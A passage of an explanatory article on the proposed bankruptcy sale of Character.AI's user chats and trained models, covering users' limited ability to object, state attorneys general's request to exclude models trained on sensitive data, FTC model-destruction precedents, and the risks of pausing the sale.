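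Anyone with a legal interest in the case could also object in court, but the process was unsuited to ordinary users. The company filed the 60-page contract with Smirks and Pangs on a Monday, and objections to its choice of that bidder were due by 9 p.m. on Wednesday. They had to be in writing and state their legal and factual basis. In practice, users depended on the states, the US Trustee and the ombudsman to object for them.

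Users could not choose the buyer, limit what it did with their chats, or refuse the transfer and keep their accounts. Under the terms the states objected to, users also could not count on the buyer to delete their data later, although state privacy laws may still give some of them a right to deletion. Saubestre had expected the old privacy policy to bind the buyer unless users agreed to a change, but she said so before the company filed the signed contract.

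Others could not act because they had forgotten an old account or never knew that their child had one. Jones notes that nobody has publicly established whether the chats of Sewell Setzer, the 14-year-old whose mother sued the company, remain in its data.

### Models trained on the chats

Deleting a chat does not remove what a model has learned from it. According to Jones, Character.AI's documentation says that the company trains its models on users' interactions. Researchers can sometimes recover personal details from a trained model, although it does not store its training text as a searchable archive. Even if no details were recoverable, the buyer would still benefit from children's conversations. Leaving minors' accounts out of the sale does not solve this problem if the models learned from their chats.

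The attorneys general therefore asked the judge to exclude models trained on sensitive data, and cited FTC orders requiring companies to destroy models. In 2022 the FTC required the weight-loss company WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo to destroy any models built with data from children under 13 in Kurbo's programme. An earlier order required the photo app company Everalbum to destroy models built with users' biometric data. These orders are precedents for the remedy, but no court has ruled that Character.AI collected its training data unlawfully.

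Jones wants the judge to pause the sale of the data and models until the company has shown where they came from. A pause also has risks for users, because a bankrupt company may not be able to pay for its servers for long, and if the sale fell through, every user could lose their characters. Destroying the models would also change or end those characters, even for adults who were happy for the company to use their chats.

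The judge may be able to find out which models are affected before deciding. According to the states' filings, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied.
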